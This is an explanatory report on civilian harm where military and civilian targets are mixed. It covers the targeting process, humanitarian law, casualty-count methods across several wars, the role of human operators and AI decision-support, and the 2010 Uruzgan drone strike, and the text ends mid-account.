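# Civilian harm where military and civilian targets are mixed, and how far human operators prevent it

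## How a strike is decided and where people come into it

Civilian harm in war means deaths and injuries among people who take no part in the fighting, and damage to their homes and services. Much of it occurs where military and civilian people or objects are so close together, or look so alike, that an attack on one puts the other at risk. Armed forces try to limit this harm through law and planning procedures, and by having people authorise or supervise attacks.

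How well those people do their work has become a practical question because militaries are bringing artificial intelligence into decisions about whom to target, how much force to use and how to weigh the expected harm to civilians, according to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics at a Washington hearing warned that such targeting may become too fast for people to check. United Nations talks on weapons that choose their own targets ended in November 2026 with a plan for further talks and no firm commitment, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Much of the dispute depends on what human decision-makers achieve now, which is hard to judge without knowing what they do.

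### Four forms of intermixing

The clearest case is fighters among residents, such as a command post in a block of flats or a rocket team in a courtyard. The attacker may know exactly what the target is and still be unable to hit it without hitting nearby residents.

When fighters wear no uniform, the attacker can be unsure who is a fighter and who is a civilian. A man digging beside a road at night may be burying a bomb or clearing a ditch, and the attacker has to infer which from the man's behaviour, often seen through a camera several kilometres away.

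A dual-use object, such as a bridge or a power station, serves both civilians and armed forces. Such objects are usually easy to identify, but the consequences of striking them are harder to judge because they can occur later and far from the blast, as when a hospital loses electricity or water pumps stop. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) gives the example of an oil refinery, where a strike on the wrong point could start a fire that endangers the population and permanently ruins the plant. The planners therefore need someone who understands refineries.

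Some civilian buildings are next to a military base or used to be part of one. A school may share a wall with a barracks, and a clinic may occupy an old headquarters that looks unchanged from above. Much of the harm in such places comes from out-of-date information. Ekelhof describes how insurgents might use a hospital as a command centre and then move out, with local people starting to return within a week. An attacker relying on the previous week's information would not know that civilians were there.

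### The legal rules

Three rules of international humanitarian law, the law on conduct in war, apply to every attack. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) restate them in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. Civilians who take a direct part in the fighting are lawful targets while they do so. A building or bridge is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The law has no separate class for dual-use objects, so a power station that passes this test is a military objective. The harm to civilians from attacking it is assessed under the next rule, although lawyers disagree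 about how much indirect harm an attacker has to count.

The rule of proportionality bans attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Compliance depends on what the commander could reasonably expect beforehand, so the death toll alone cannot prove that an attack was lawful or unlawful under this rule. Civilian harm and military advantage also have no common unit. Boulanin and colleagues point out that nobody can fix the relation between them in numbers, so someone has to make a value judgement.

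Those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least keep it low, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be disproportionate. What is feasible depends heavily on the circumstances, because a staff with three weeks can check things that a patrol under fire cannot.

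Sometimes the enemy deliberately mixes civilians with military targets. Using civilians as human shields is unlawful, but under article 51 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, it does not release the attacker from its obligations towards civilians, including the duty to take precautions. Civilians whom fighters hold in a building against their will therefore still count in the proportionality judgement, though lawyers disagree about people who volunteer as shields. The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, but the ICRC regards distinction, proportionality and precautions as customary law, which binds every state.

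### One planned strike, step by step

Suppose an air force suspects that enemy technicians assemble attack drones in a workshop on the ground floor of a three-storey building. Families live on the two floors above, and another house stands next door. The example and its numbers are invented, but the steps broadly follow the NATO procedure that Ekelhof describes. Their order and names vary between forces.

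Political leaders set limits before anyone looks at this workshop. In NATO, the North Atlantic Council, which represents the member states, approves broad sets of targets, and the joint commander turns its guidance into objectives and restrictions. Drone production falls within an approved set, so an analyst can propose the workshop as a target and open a file recording where it is, what it does and what the enemy would lose if it were hit. NATO reserves the term "nomination" for a later step, when the air, land or sea component submits a target that its staff have already checked.

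Staff then verify the target. They vet it by checking that the intelligence is correct and that the building serves the function listed in the file. They also validate it by asking whether an attack would advance the commander's objectives and comply with the law and the rules of engagement, which are a force's orders on when and against whom its members may use weapons. Analysis of a target can take months, so the file may be out of date by the time anyone wants to use it, and Ekelhof warns that a staff that skips vetting risks attacking the wrong thing. In *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, Aftergood (2016) publicized a similar warning in the Pentagon's manual on target development about "negative strategic repercussions" from carelessness at this stage.

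For ten days a drone films the street, and analysts assemble a pattern of life, a record of normal activity that helps them tell civilian from hostile behaviour. Vans arrive after midnight and leave before dawn. Fourteen people sleep upstairs, and by ten in the morning all but four have gone out. The film strengthens or weakens the belief that the workshop is military, and it shows when the fewest people are at home. But an overhead camera can't count a grandmother who never goes outdoors. Inference from behaviour is even less reliable when the attacker has no other evidence. *AI and Autonomy in War*, by the American research organisation CNA, recommends keeping AI out of "signature strikes", in which the attackers have not specifically identified the targets and select them because their activity resembles a combatant's.

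Planners now match a weapon to the target and make a collateral damage estimate. In its simplest form, the estimate multiplies the number of civilians in each place within reach of the blast by the chance that each of them dies, then adds the results. A large bomb at night, with fourteen people upstairs at a 90 per cent risk of death and ten next door at 20 per cent, gives an estimate of 12.6 plus 2, or 14.6 deaths. A smaller bomb at ten in the morning, with a fuse that delays the burst until the bomb is inside the workshop, puts four people upstairs at a 50 per cent risk and five next door at 10 per cent, for an estimate of 2.5 deaths. But the morning strike offers less military advantage, because the technicians work at night and would probably survive it.

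The estimate is then compared with the casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher approval or is ruled out. If the value is five, the local commander may authorise the morning strike, but the night strike has to go to a more senior headquarters. The value is an administrative limit and does not replace the proportionality test. Two expected deaths may be excessive for a trivial target, and a strike above the value may still be lawful. Commanders can also set different values for different targets, and reporting on the war in Gaza describes values that rose with the rank of the person under attack. The value is only as reliable as the estimate it is compared with. If the analysts have missed a family of six in a back room upstairs, the true figure for the morning strike is 5.5 instead of 2.5, and the more senior headquarters should have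 made the decision.

A legal adviser reviews the file and gives an opinion, but the commander decides. In NATO, the case first goes to a board of advisers and representatives of the services and member states. The commander then approves the target, rejects it or suspends it, for instance because the intelligence is insufficient. An approved target goes on a prioritised list, and the commander later assigns it to a unit, whose planners repeat much of the work in more detail.

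The aircrew find the building, confirm its position, watch it and release the bomb. They can call off the attack until the release, but after that there is usually little anyone can do. If a school bus pulls up outside before the release, the duty of precautions requires them to reconsider.

The last step is assessment. Analysts can see quite quickly whether the bomb hit the right coordinates, but civilian deaths are harder to establish. Ekelhof notes that in air campaigns these deaths may stay hidden unless someone examines the site on the ground. A force with no troops nearby may never learn that the family of six existed, in which case its next estimate will repeat the mistake.

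Ekelhof based this account on NATO doctrine, courses and exercises, and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners. It is good evidence of how Western staffs intend to work, but it does not measure how many errors each step catches. Other armed forces may merge the steps or skip some.

### The same building in an urgent strike

Suppose a patrol comes under fire from the top floor of a building and calls for an aircraft, which arrives in six minutes. There is no target file, and the pilot can observe the pattern of life only during a couple of passes. Instead of a formal collateral damage estimate, someone asks over the radio whether anyone has seen civilians. The lawyer, if one is available, hears a summary of a few sentences. Ekelhof observes that forces acting in self-defence go through no elaborate targeting process, have less time to plan and face fewer policy constraints.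 Their legal duties still apply, but they can feasibly do less to meet them.

Some targets fall between the two cases because staff have not prepared them but they pose no immediate threat. An example is a missile launcher that will drive off within the hour. Long campaigns tend to produce more of these targets. NATO members found in the Balkans, in Libya in 2011 and at the start of the campaign against Islamic State that they could run out of prepared targets within days or weeks, after which a force mostly reacts to targets as they appear.

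A person approved the attack in both versions of the story, but the approval was based on ten days of film and the work of perhaps dozens of people in one, and on a glance and a voice on the radio in the other. Human approval is therefore weak evidence of how thoroughly a strike was checked.

### Three places where people exercise control

People can prevent harm to civilians in the same building as a target at three points. Politicians and senior commanders set the cut-off value for expected civilian casualties, the restrictions on weapons and the rules of engagement, often months ahead and without any particular building in mind. Analysts, lawyers and target boards decide whether an address belongs on the target list. The pilot, drone operator or commander on the spot makes the final decision to attack or hold back.

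Each of them can know different things. The operator sees the children in the doorway but cannot tell that the file on the workshop is three years old. The analyst can check the file's date but will not be watching when the children come home. A general who lowers the cut-off value from five to two sends hundreds of strikes up for higher approval, including even the morning strike, without having heard of any of them.

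Ekelhof criticises public debate for concentrating on the final decision, since much of the choice of target happens earlier, and cites an estimate that intelligence work makes up 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. CNA likewise describes human control as spread across law and policy, rules of engagement, target development and execution. This description is sound, but the final check still matters because only the people at the end of the chain have current information about conditions on the street. In urgent strikes, they also supply nearly all the control.

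American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and British policy calls for "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Neither phrase specifies when in the process people must exercise that judgement or oversight.

### Approval, supervision and autonomy

The final decision can take several forms. Under human approval, a person must authorise each attack before it happens. Under human supervision, the system can attack by itself, but a person watches it and can stop it. Under full autonomy, nobody authorises or supervises attacks once the weapon is active. Specialists often speak of a human "in the loop" for approval and "on the loop" for supervision.

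An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. This definition includes supervised systems. It is close to the one in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, but states have no common definition (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Pentagon also defines "semi-autonomous" weapons, which may attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

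The same weapon can operate with or without a human approving each target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, an American drone that its maker, Anduril, markets as having an operator "on the loop". The company's chief executive said in 2023 that, in the field, the operator still had to make the final decision on each target. This requirement came from policy, not a technical limit. The article also considers a case in which an officer sends drones against a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt single tanks across the area, it is doubtful whether the officer really selected those targets.

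Weapons that can attack with no one in or on the loop have existed since at least the early 1990s, when Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radars by itself. Just Security adds the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025 and which can reportedly perceive, select and attack targets without an operator. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the V2U is the closest anyone has come to end-to-end autonomy, but that no force has fielded it yet. Radars can be identified by their emissions and rarely look like homes, so the Harpy's record would tell us little about using such weapons in a town.

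With autonomous weapons, people make their decision earlier. Boulanin and colleagues treat an attack as beginning when the user activates the weapon, before the user knows exactly what it will strike, when, or in what surroundings. They describe three ways to compensate: limiting what the weapon may attack, where and for how long; controlling the environment, for example by using the weapon only where there are no civilians; and having a person supervise who can intervene. Where civilians and military targets are mixed, the second is largely impossible, so preventing harm depends more on the other two.

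A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets for people to approve, but does not release weapons. Militaries adopted such software partly because they had more footage than they could review. According to Ekelhof, American analysts in 2018 could process only 10 to 15 per cent of what their drones recorded, and each live feed occupied at least three people. These systems formally differ from autonomous weapons because a person still approves or rejects each target, but how much this matters in practice depends on what that person can check. Software that chooses which images an analyst sees, and labels a figure as hostile, influences the decision before anyone makes it. It also encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

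CSIS argues that software that assigns targets and decides when to strike should itself count as an autonomous weapon, whatever weapon carries out the strike. Citing Bloomberg, *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) reports that unpublished American targeting doctrine from April 2026 allows AI, under human supervision, to start some steps that a human operator previously had to initiate. It also reports an official's assurance that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets on their own. The law holds commanders responsible for their targeting decisions but sets no explicit limit on where in the process they may use AI, according to a CNN story on the website of KTVZ, a local American station.

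### Misidentification and collateral damage

Suppose the morning strike on the workshop goes ahead and kills three residents. If technicians were building drones there, the deaths are collateral damage, which is civilian harm from an attack on a target that the attacker correctly identified as military. If the men downstairs were repairing washing machines, the attack was a misidentification, because the air force struck a civilian object believing it was a military target.

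Collateral damage can be reduced by changing the weapon or the hour, giving warnings, lowering the cut-off value, or not striking the building. Most of these measures do little to prevent misidentification. The planners had counted the repairmen as enemy technicians and left them out of the estimate, so their deaths would not have counted towards even a cut-off value of one. A more accurate bomb would only have made their deaths more likely. They might have been saved by a more recent target file, longer observation, a second source, or someone with the authority to say that the vans were delivering spare parts. The law also separates the duty to verify that a target is military from the duty to limit incidental harm.

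Some cases are hard to classify as either misidentification or collateral damage. The deaths of the unseen family in the back room would count as collateral damage, since the target was what the attackers thought it was, but better observation could have prevented them. Investigators estimating the share of civilian deaths caused by misidentification have to settle such cases one at a time. Their answer affects how much machines can be expected to help. Software that recognised people and objects more accurately than a tired analyst could reduce misidentification and find more of the hidden families, but it would not settle how many of their deaths are acceptable to destroy a drone workshop.

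## What casualty counts show about fighting among civilians

Counts of civilian deaths in the same campaign can differ by a factor of five or more. Part of the gap arises because an air force with nobody on the ground misses some deaths, but much of it arises because organisations differ in what they accept as proof and whom they count as a civilian.

### Who counts, and how

The UN mission in Afghanistan, UNAMA, recorded a civilian death only if at least three independent types of source supported it, for example a witness, a doctor and a community leader, according to its *Afghanistan Annual Report on Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2020). Its staff visited the site when security allowed. UNAMA left out cases that did not meet this standard and victims whose civilian status it could not establish, and it acknowledges that its totals may be too low.

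Airwars, a nonprofit group based in London, mostly works from a distance. Its researchers gather what residents, relatives and local media publish in their own languages, use photographs and satellite images to locate each strike, and give every incident a minimum and maximum number of deaths. Airwars' *Why did they bomb us?* (2021) explains how they grade the evidence. An incident is "fair" when two or more credible sources report it, "contested" when sources blame different forces, and "confirmed" only when the attacker accepts responsibility. The method works in places that investigators can't enter, as long as people there can publish what they saw.

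Investigators on the ground get better evidence, but about fewer strikes. For Amnesty International's *War of annihilation* (2018), researchers spent two weeks in the Syrian city of Raqqa, where they visited 42 strike sites and interviewed 112 witnesses and survivors. Action on Armed Violence, a British charity, records strikes reported by English-language news media. This allows comparisons across many wars, but small strikes go unreported when fighting intensifies.

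Armed forces start their counts of civilian casualties from their own strike logs and video. These records show what they fired, when and at what, so they can rule out reports of casualties in places they did not hit. But overhead video does not show who is buried under rubble.

### Afghanistan in 2019

The UN counted 546 civilians killed by international airstrikes in Afghanistan in 2019, while the United States counted 97 killed by its own forces. The UN figure also includes strikes by any other foreign air force, but that probably explains little of the gap, since US aircraft dropped 7,423 munitions in the country that year.

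With ground operations included, the totals were 559 and 108, according to Just Security's *Grading DOD's Annual Civilian Casualties Report*. The American figure rests on the 57 reports of civilian casualties that the Pentagon judged credible, out of 541 it received. Several reports can concern the same event, so the other 484 should not be counted as 484 missed incidents. Similarly, when UNAMA sent Afghanistan's intelligence service details of incidents, the service replied about 107 and accepted that it had harmed civilians in 19 of them.

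Some of the disagreement is about who counts as a civilian. UNAMA counts people as civilians if they support an armed group without fighting for it, and it verified deaths among people who processed drugs, drove taxis for Taliban fighters or collected religious donations. UNAMA says the Pentagon's law of war manual allows attacks on some of these people. The two sides could therefore agree on who died in a strike and still record different numbers of civilian deaths. Nobody has published an estimate of how much of the gap this explains.

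More airstrikes brought more allegations, and the review board that voted on them fell behind. In the first half of 2019, the command abolished the board and gave the central role to a smaller team of specialists.

US and UN counts could match when investigators shared evidence. After two American airstrikes on a house in Sangin district in January 2019, UNAMA passed its information to the US investigator, who confirmed 15 civilian deaths, the same number UNAMA had found. Nationwide, the counts still differed. Airwars reported that in 2020, when there were far fewer strikes, the United States admitted 20 civilian deaths and the UN counted 89.

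### The campaign against Islamic State

For *The Uncounted* (2017), the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of more than a hundred coalition airstrikes in three areas of northern Iraq and found that about one strike in five had killed a civilian. The rate implied by the coalition's own figures was about one in 157. The journalists visited inhabited areas that Islamic State had held, so their rate may be too high for strikes on desert positions or oil wells, but that alone seems unlikely to explain a thirtyfold difference.

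Airwars' *Patterns of harm analysis*, published in December 2024, gives at least 8,000 civilian deaths from US and partner action over the whole campaign. The US government has admitted just over 1,400 casualties, and Airwars brought it almost half of those cases. The counts differed by a larger factor late in the campaign. The Star-Advertiser's *U.S. military killed 132 civilians in wars last year, Pentagon says* (2020) compares an Airwars estimate of 416 to 1,030 deaths in the first six months of 2019 with 22 in the Pentagon's report.

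Counts of civilians killed in the 2017 battle for Raqqa vary widely with the standard of proof. The Pentagon accepts that its strikes "more likely than not" killed 178 civilians. Amnesty International and Airwars verified 641 deaths on the ground, according to *Military's Bloody Battle for Raqqa Seen as ‘Cautionary Tale’* (2022). PAX and Airwars' *Through the Rubble* (2020) attributes at least 1,600 deaths to the coalition. The Airwars total reaches 2,556 if it includes the 956 deaths for which sources also blame someone else.

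The Pentagon asked RAND, an American research organisation, to find out what had gone wrong. RAND's team interviewed more than 80 people and read strike logs and casualty assessments. Its report, *Civilian Casualties*, describes an extreme case of fighters and civilians being mixed together. Islamic State fighters had dug tunnels between buildings, hung canopies over streets to block the view from the air and forced civilians into front-line positions. The coalition had encircled the city, which made it more dangerous for residents to leave.

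Most of the airstrikes were urgent. Local allied troops, pinned down by snipers, called for them and often left American planners only minutes to look for civilians. The planners had few sources inside the city and relied on overhead cameras that could not show people in basements. The allied troops, short of fighters, often preferred to have a whole building destroyed rather than search it for one sniper. According to Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022), RAND found that commanders throughout the chain of command had stressed protecting civilians, and it did not accuse the coalition of breaking the law of war. The people who approved these strikes meant to spare civilians but often lacked the information to do so.

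The way officials counted civilian deaths was part of the problem. They were supposed to investigate whenever a civilian death was more likely than not, but RAND found that in practice they wanted a "smoking gun". Before the battle, the coalition bombed a former school that it believed held fighters and weapons. Officials saw no clear evidence of civilians in images of the wreckage and dismissed the reports of civilian deaths. Human Rights Watch staff visited the site, learned that displaced families had been living there and collected the names of 40 dead. RAND's researchers saw the same pattern dozens of times. Staff filed the completed assessments away, and even the units involved often never heard the result.

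### One air force in two settings

Wars usually differ in both setting and attacker, so comparing their casualty counts makes it hard to separate the effects of the two. Comparing Israel's air campaigns in Gaza and Syria partly avoids this problem because the attacker is the same. Israel's air force bombed Gaza for eleven days in May 2021, and by then it had been striking Iranian-linked forces in Syria for eight years. Airwars used the same method to count casualties in both campaigns.

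| | Gaza, May 2021 | Syria, January 2013 to October 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Probable civilian deaths from Israeli strikes | 151–192 | 14–40 |
| Deaths among fighters and soldiers | about 90–100 | at least 631 |
| Known strikes | about 1,500, declared by Israel | 185 reviewed, out of many hundreds |
| Incidents with reports of civilian harm | 116 | 22 |
| Share of those incidents that also harmed a fighter | 18 per cent | more than 75 per cent |

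In Gaza, between one and a half and two civilians died for every fighter. In Syria, at least fifteen fighters or soldiers died for every civilian, and the researchers looked for fighters' deaths only from 2018 onwards. Even if Israel caused all 97 civilian deaths in Syria that anyone blamed on it, more than six fighters or soldiers would still have died for every civilian.

Population density explains much of this. Gaza City has more than 9,000 people per square kilometre, against about 5,700 in London. In Syria, most of the places Israel hit were airfields, convoys and weapons stores away from towns. In the province of Deir ez-Zor, 23 attacks killed between 253 and 334 fighters, and Airwars found no local claims of civilian harm. But about 45 per cent of the estimated civilian casualties in Syria occurred in the capital, Damascus, according to Airwars' *Israeli strikes on Gaza in May* (2021).

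The share of incidents that also harmed a fighter is harder to interpret. In 95 of the 116 Gaza incidents, Airwars found no report of a dead or injured fighter, which puts the share at 18 per cent. Airwars' *Gaza and Syria* (2021), a shorter account of the research, puts it at around 30 per cent, which still leaves a wide gap. Some of these strikes may have hit the wrong place, but the lack of reported fighter casualties could have other explanations. Hamas restricts what people in Gaza can publish about its losses, a tunnel or rocket store can be a military target with nobody in it, and a fighter may leave a building before the strike.

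The two campaigns differed in their targets as well as their setting. Israel chose to attack fighters at home in Gaza, which it rarely did in Syria. Airwars found 17 such incidents in Gaza, which killed 27 to 33 civilians and 10 or 11 fighters. Four attacks on tunnels killed 56 to 68 civilians. Unless the two groups overlap, these 21 incidents account for about half of all the civilian deaths. The worst, on al-Wahda Street, killed as many as 49 people when buildings collapsed above a suspected command centre. The Israeli military had not known exactly where the centre was or how far it extended under the houses.

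Time pressure also differed. Palestinian groups fired about 4,300 rockets during the eleven days. Daniel Reisner, a former head of the Israeli military's legal department, told Airwars that commanders facing rocket fire do not have the three weeks they might otherwise spend preparing to kill one person. But time pressure cannot explain everything, because most of the strikes on fighters' homes came in the first four days, and Airwars infers that the targets came from a list that officers and lawyers had approved in advance. Israel has not published its rules of engagement for either place, so outsiders cannot check whether it accepted more civilian deaths in Gaza.

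The evidence is also uneven. The researchers had 3,903 sources for Gaza and 686 for Syria, and in half of the Syrian incidents some sources blamed another cause, such as falling Syrian air-defence missiles. Strikes are also hard to compare, because the Syrian strikes that local people reported were probably the more noticeable ones, and one reported "strike" there could cover two dozen sites in a night. This may partly explain why civilian harm followed about 12 per cent of the reviewed strikes in Syria but 8 per cent of the declared strikes in Gaza, which seems to reverse the result. The comparison supports the claim that hitting targets among homes kills many more civilians for each fighter killed, but it cannot separate the effect of density from the effect of choosing those targets.

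### Gaza in October 2023

After Hamas led an attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 that killed at least 1,200 people, Israel began a bombing campaign in Gaza. Airwars counted at least 5,139 civilian deaths there from 7 to 31 October, in 606 incidents, and had about 200 more incidents still to assess. The deadliest month it had previously recorded was March 2017 in Iraq, when coalition action killed at least 1,470 civilians during the battle of Mosul. Its highest total for Raqqa was 2,556 deaths over four months, about half the Gaza figure.

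Better records in Gaza may account for some of the difference. Airwars could identify 90 per cent of the victims there but only 4 per cent in Mosul, where more deaths may have gone unreported. The Mosul figure also excludes people killed by Islamic State and by Iraqi ground forces. Estimates of deaths caused by all sides in that battle, which lasted about eight months, range from 9,000 to 20,000. Even the highest estimate averages about 2,500 a month, less than half the toll in Gaza over 25 days. The health ministry's separate list also supports the Gaza names, as it included 75 per cent of the nearly 3,000 that researchers collected from public posts.

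The most useful comparison may be with Gaza itself in 2021. The territory and the air force were the same and the population density had hardly changed, yet the minimum number of civilian deaths per day rose about fifteenfold, from 14 to 206, and deaths per harmful incident rose from a little over one to more than eight. Density therefore cannot explain the increase. Deaths rose partly because extended families had gathered in whichever home they thought safest, so one bomb could kill many relatives. Airwars found that 88 per cent of the dead were killed alongside at least one family member. Israel also bombed at an exceptional pace. It said it dropped 6,000 bombs in the first week, more than 850 a day, while the highest known figure for one day in Raqqa was 500. Looser limits on expected deaths and the software Israel used to find targets may also have contributed, but casualty counts alone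 cannot separate their effects.

There was public evidence that a fighter died in only 26 of the 606 incidents, or 4 per cent. This figure can't be used to estimate how often Israel hit a military target, because Airwars does not accept the attacker's word alone as proof that a victim was a fighter, and it leaves out strikes that killed only fighters. At least 522 civilians also died in those 26 incidents, an average of about 20 per incident. If the fighters were the intended targets, these cases look like collateral damage on a very large scale.

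### Deaths per strike

People often judge how careful an air force is by the average number of civilians killed per strike. Action on Armed Violence's *Numbers of civilian deaths per airstrike in 2023 Gaza far higher* gives an average of 10.1 for Gaza in October 2023, compared with 1.7 in May 2021 and 7.4 worldwide from 2013 to 2022. The figure for Mosul in March 2017 is 20.7. By this measure, Israel's bombing in October 2023 looks much deadlier than in May 2021 and about half as deadly as the coalition's bombing of Mosul.

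The average covers only strikes that killed or injured a civilian, so it can rise even when civilian harm falls. Suppose an air force carries out 100 strikes, of which 40 harm nobody, 50 kill one civilian each and 10 kill ten each. That makes 150 deaths in 60 harmful strikes, an average of 2.5. Now suppose better checks prevent the 50 single deaths. The total falls to 100, but the average quadruples to 10 because it now covers only the ten deadliest strikes.

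News coverage has the same effect as those hypothetical checks, because in a very intense battle reporters are more likely to hear about a strike that kills fifty people than one that kills a single person. Action on Armed Violence recorded only 29 harmful strikes in Mosul in all of March 2017, so a few very deadly ones could have greatly raised the average. For Gaza in October 2023 it recorded 2,798 deaths, little more than half the Airwars minimum. The charity says it can't tell whether Gaza's lower average reflects more careful targeting or bodies not yet found.

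What counts as one "strike" also varies. On the night of the al-Wahda Street attack, Israel said it had hit about thirty targets with roughly 100 guided weapons, while Airwars recorded the deaths on that street as one incident. Deaths per strike can still be informative within one war if the same people count in the same way throughout, but the ratio is weak evidence for ranking air forces in different wars.

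### Drones with live video in Ukraine

Airwars left Ukraine out of its comparisons because official and unofficial information about victims there is so limited. The UN's human rights monitors do count casualties there by weapon. In 2025 they recorded 577 civilians killed and 3,288 injured by short-range drones, up from 226 killed and 1,528 injured in 2024. A pilot usually steers such a drone from a few kilometres away, watching live video from its camera, and either drops a grenade or flies the drone into the target.

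These pilots can see far more than the crews over Raqqa could, yet their drones have not spared civilians around the southern city of Kherson, which suggests that poor information is not the main reason civilians die. The UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine concluded in May 2025 that Russian forces had deliberately attacked civilians there with drones, and that the attacks amounted to war crimes and to murder as a crime against humanity. It found that pilots had followed people on foot, on bicycles and in cars, and had also struck ambulances. The commission drew on interviews with residents and on videos of the attacks, many of them published by Telegram channels. In October 2025 it extended its findings to an area stretching more than 300 kilometres along the Dnipro river. Russia denies that it targets civilians.

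The UN's casualty figures do not separate deliberate attacks on civilians from mistakes or from strikes on soldiers that also hit bystanders. The commission could separate them in the cases it examined because it had video of what the pilot saw. Its findings show a limit to human control, because a pilot who watches the target until the last second protects civilians only if both the pilot and the commanders want to.

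### Human control and the strikes that never happened

Casualty databases don't record the harm avoided when a lawyer rejects a target or a pilot turns away. In May 2021 Israel warned the occupants of four tower blocks in Gaza, who all got out before the bombs fell. It also released footage of strikes that it said it had postponed or cancelled because civilians were present. None of these cases is among the 116 harmful incidents. Local sources mentioned a warning in only two of those incidents, but this is a poor guide to whether warnings work because the sample excludes cases where a warning prevented all harm. Airwars says it cannot measure how much harm the warnings prevented.

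People authorised the strikes in Afghanistan, Raqqa and Gaza, so the counts also include no similar set of attacks without human approval for comparison. The thousands of deaths prove that approval does not always prevent civilian harm, but we cannot tell from the totals whether it prevented thousands more deaths or hardly any.

A casualty count also usually can't distinguish misidentification from collateral damage. If a family is killed in a flat and no source mentions a fighter, the attackers may have had the wrong address, relied on outdated information about the right one, or known about the family and judged the target important enough to strike anyway. The database entry is the same in each case, and only the target file, the video and the people who made the decision can show which it was.

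## What investigations of single attacks show about human error

Researchers working for the US military have used such records to estimate how often American forces attacked civilians they mistook for fighters. CNA (2018) attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification and nearly all the rest to collateral damage. The misidentification figure often comes up in arguments about whether human approval protects civilians, because people made those identifications.

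### Where the figure comes from

CNA does not show its calculation. *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), an earlier paper by Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, part of the Pentagon's Joint Staff, calls misidentification the primary cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan and cites the U.S. Department of Defense's *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* (2010). A core team of four wrote that study from military casualty data and interviews in Afghanistan and Qatar. They counted civilians whom coalition forces had killed or wounded, and described their data as "ranging from robust to mixed quality to nonexistent". Reliable counts began only in 2009, the eighth year of the war. Larry Lewis, a CNA analyst, worked on all three publications, so they do not independently confirm each other.

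Lawfare reports the finding differently, as half of all incidents rather than half of civilian deaths, from a study of more than 2,000 incidents. The two shares could differ considerably. For example, if nine checkpoint shootings each kill one driver mistaken for an attacker, and one bomb aimed at real fighters also kills nine neighbours, misidentification accounts for 90 per cent of the incidents but half of the civilian deaths.

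Many of these mistakes involved no aircraft. Soldiers at checkpoints and in convoys fired on drivers who did not respond to warnings, and in the first half of 2010 such shootings became the largest single cause of civilian casualties from coalition forces. The figure therefore cannot be used as an error rate for airstrikes, and even less as one for people watching video. Because it leaves out every attack that harmed no civilians, it also does not mean that half of all attacks were mistaken.

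The true share may be higher. If soldiers kill a farmer and record him as an insurgent, the mistake stays hidden unless someone goes to ask who he was. The Intercept (2020) reports that most American investigations of alleged civilian casualties do not include a site visit. But without site visits, investigators also miss collateral damage, so it is hard to say how far this distorts the share.

Soldiers also misidentify each other, so indifference to civilians cannot be the whole explanation for why they misidentify civilians. According to CNA, friendly fire caused 19 of 109 American casualties (17 per cent) in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, even though troops have strong reasons not to shoot at their own side, which wears uniforms and carries radios.

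### Uruzgan, February 2010

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, about a dozen American special forces soldiers and their Afghan partners were waiting to search Khod, a village in Uruzgan province. Several kilometres to the north, more than thirty civilians were setting out in three vehicles on the long drive to the main highway. They included shopkeepers, students, people seeking medical treatment and families visiting relatives.

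The strike that followed is unusually well documented. Cloud, Moore and Welsh (2011) published the military's record of the radio traffic and cockpit conversations in *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack*. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, an essay by the geographer Derek Gregory, draws on the official investigation's file of more than 2,000 pages.

The crew of a Predator drone watched the vehicles from an air base in Nevada. Video analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the same pictures but could reach the crew only by text message. The drone's pilot spoke by radio to an air controller on the ground in Uruzgan, who relayed information between the crew and the ground force commander. The commander, an army captain, could not see the convoy but had to decide whether to attack it.

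Suspicion began at 5:08, when the crew of an American gunship saw two of the drivers flash their lights at each other, according to The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error*, a condensed version of a Los Angeles Times reconstruction. Six minutes later the ground team radioed that the commander intended to destroy the vehicles and the people in them. He first had to establish that the people were armed and posed an imminent threat, so those watching started to look for weapons. American eavesdroppers had also picked up talk of Taliban fighters gathering for an attack. Nobody could link those voices to the vehicles, but the drone crew took them as confirmation of the suspicion.

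From then on, the crew treated ordinary behaviour as evidence against the travellers. When the passengers stopped for the dawn prayer, the camera operator said that this was what the Taliban did. The crew took a warm patch in the back of a truck for a stack of guns. When people got out without rifles, the crew supposed that they had left them in the vehicles. The camera operator remembered a recent strike on men who had shown no rifles in hours of video, although photographs of their bodies showed weapons, so the absence of visible weapons no longer counted in the travellers' favour.

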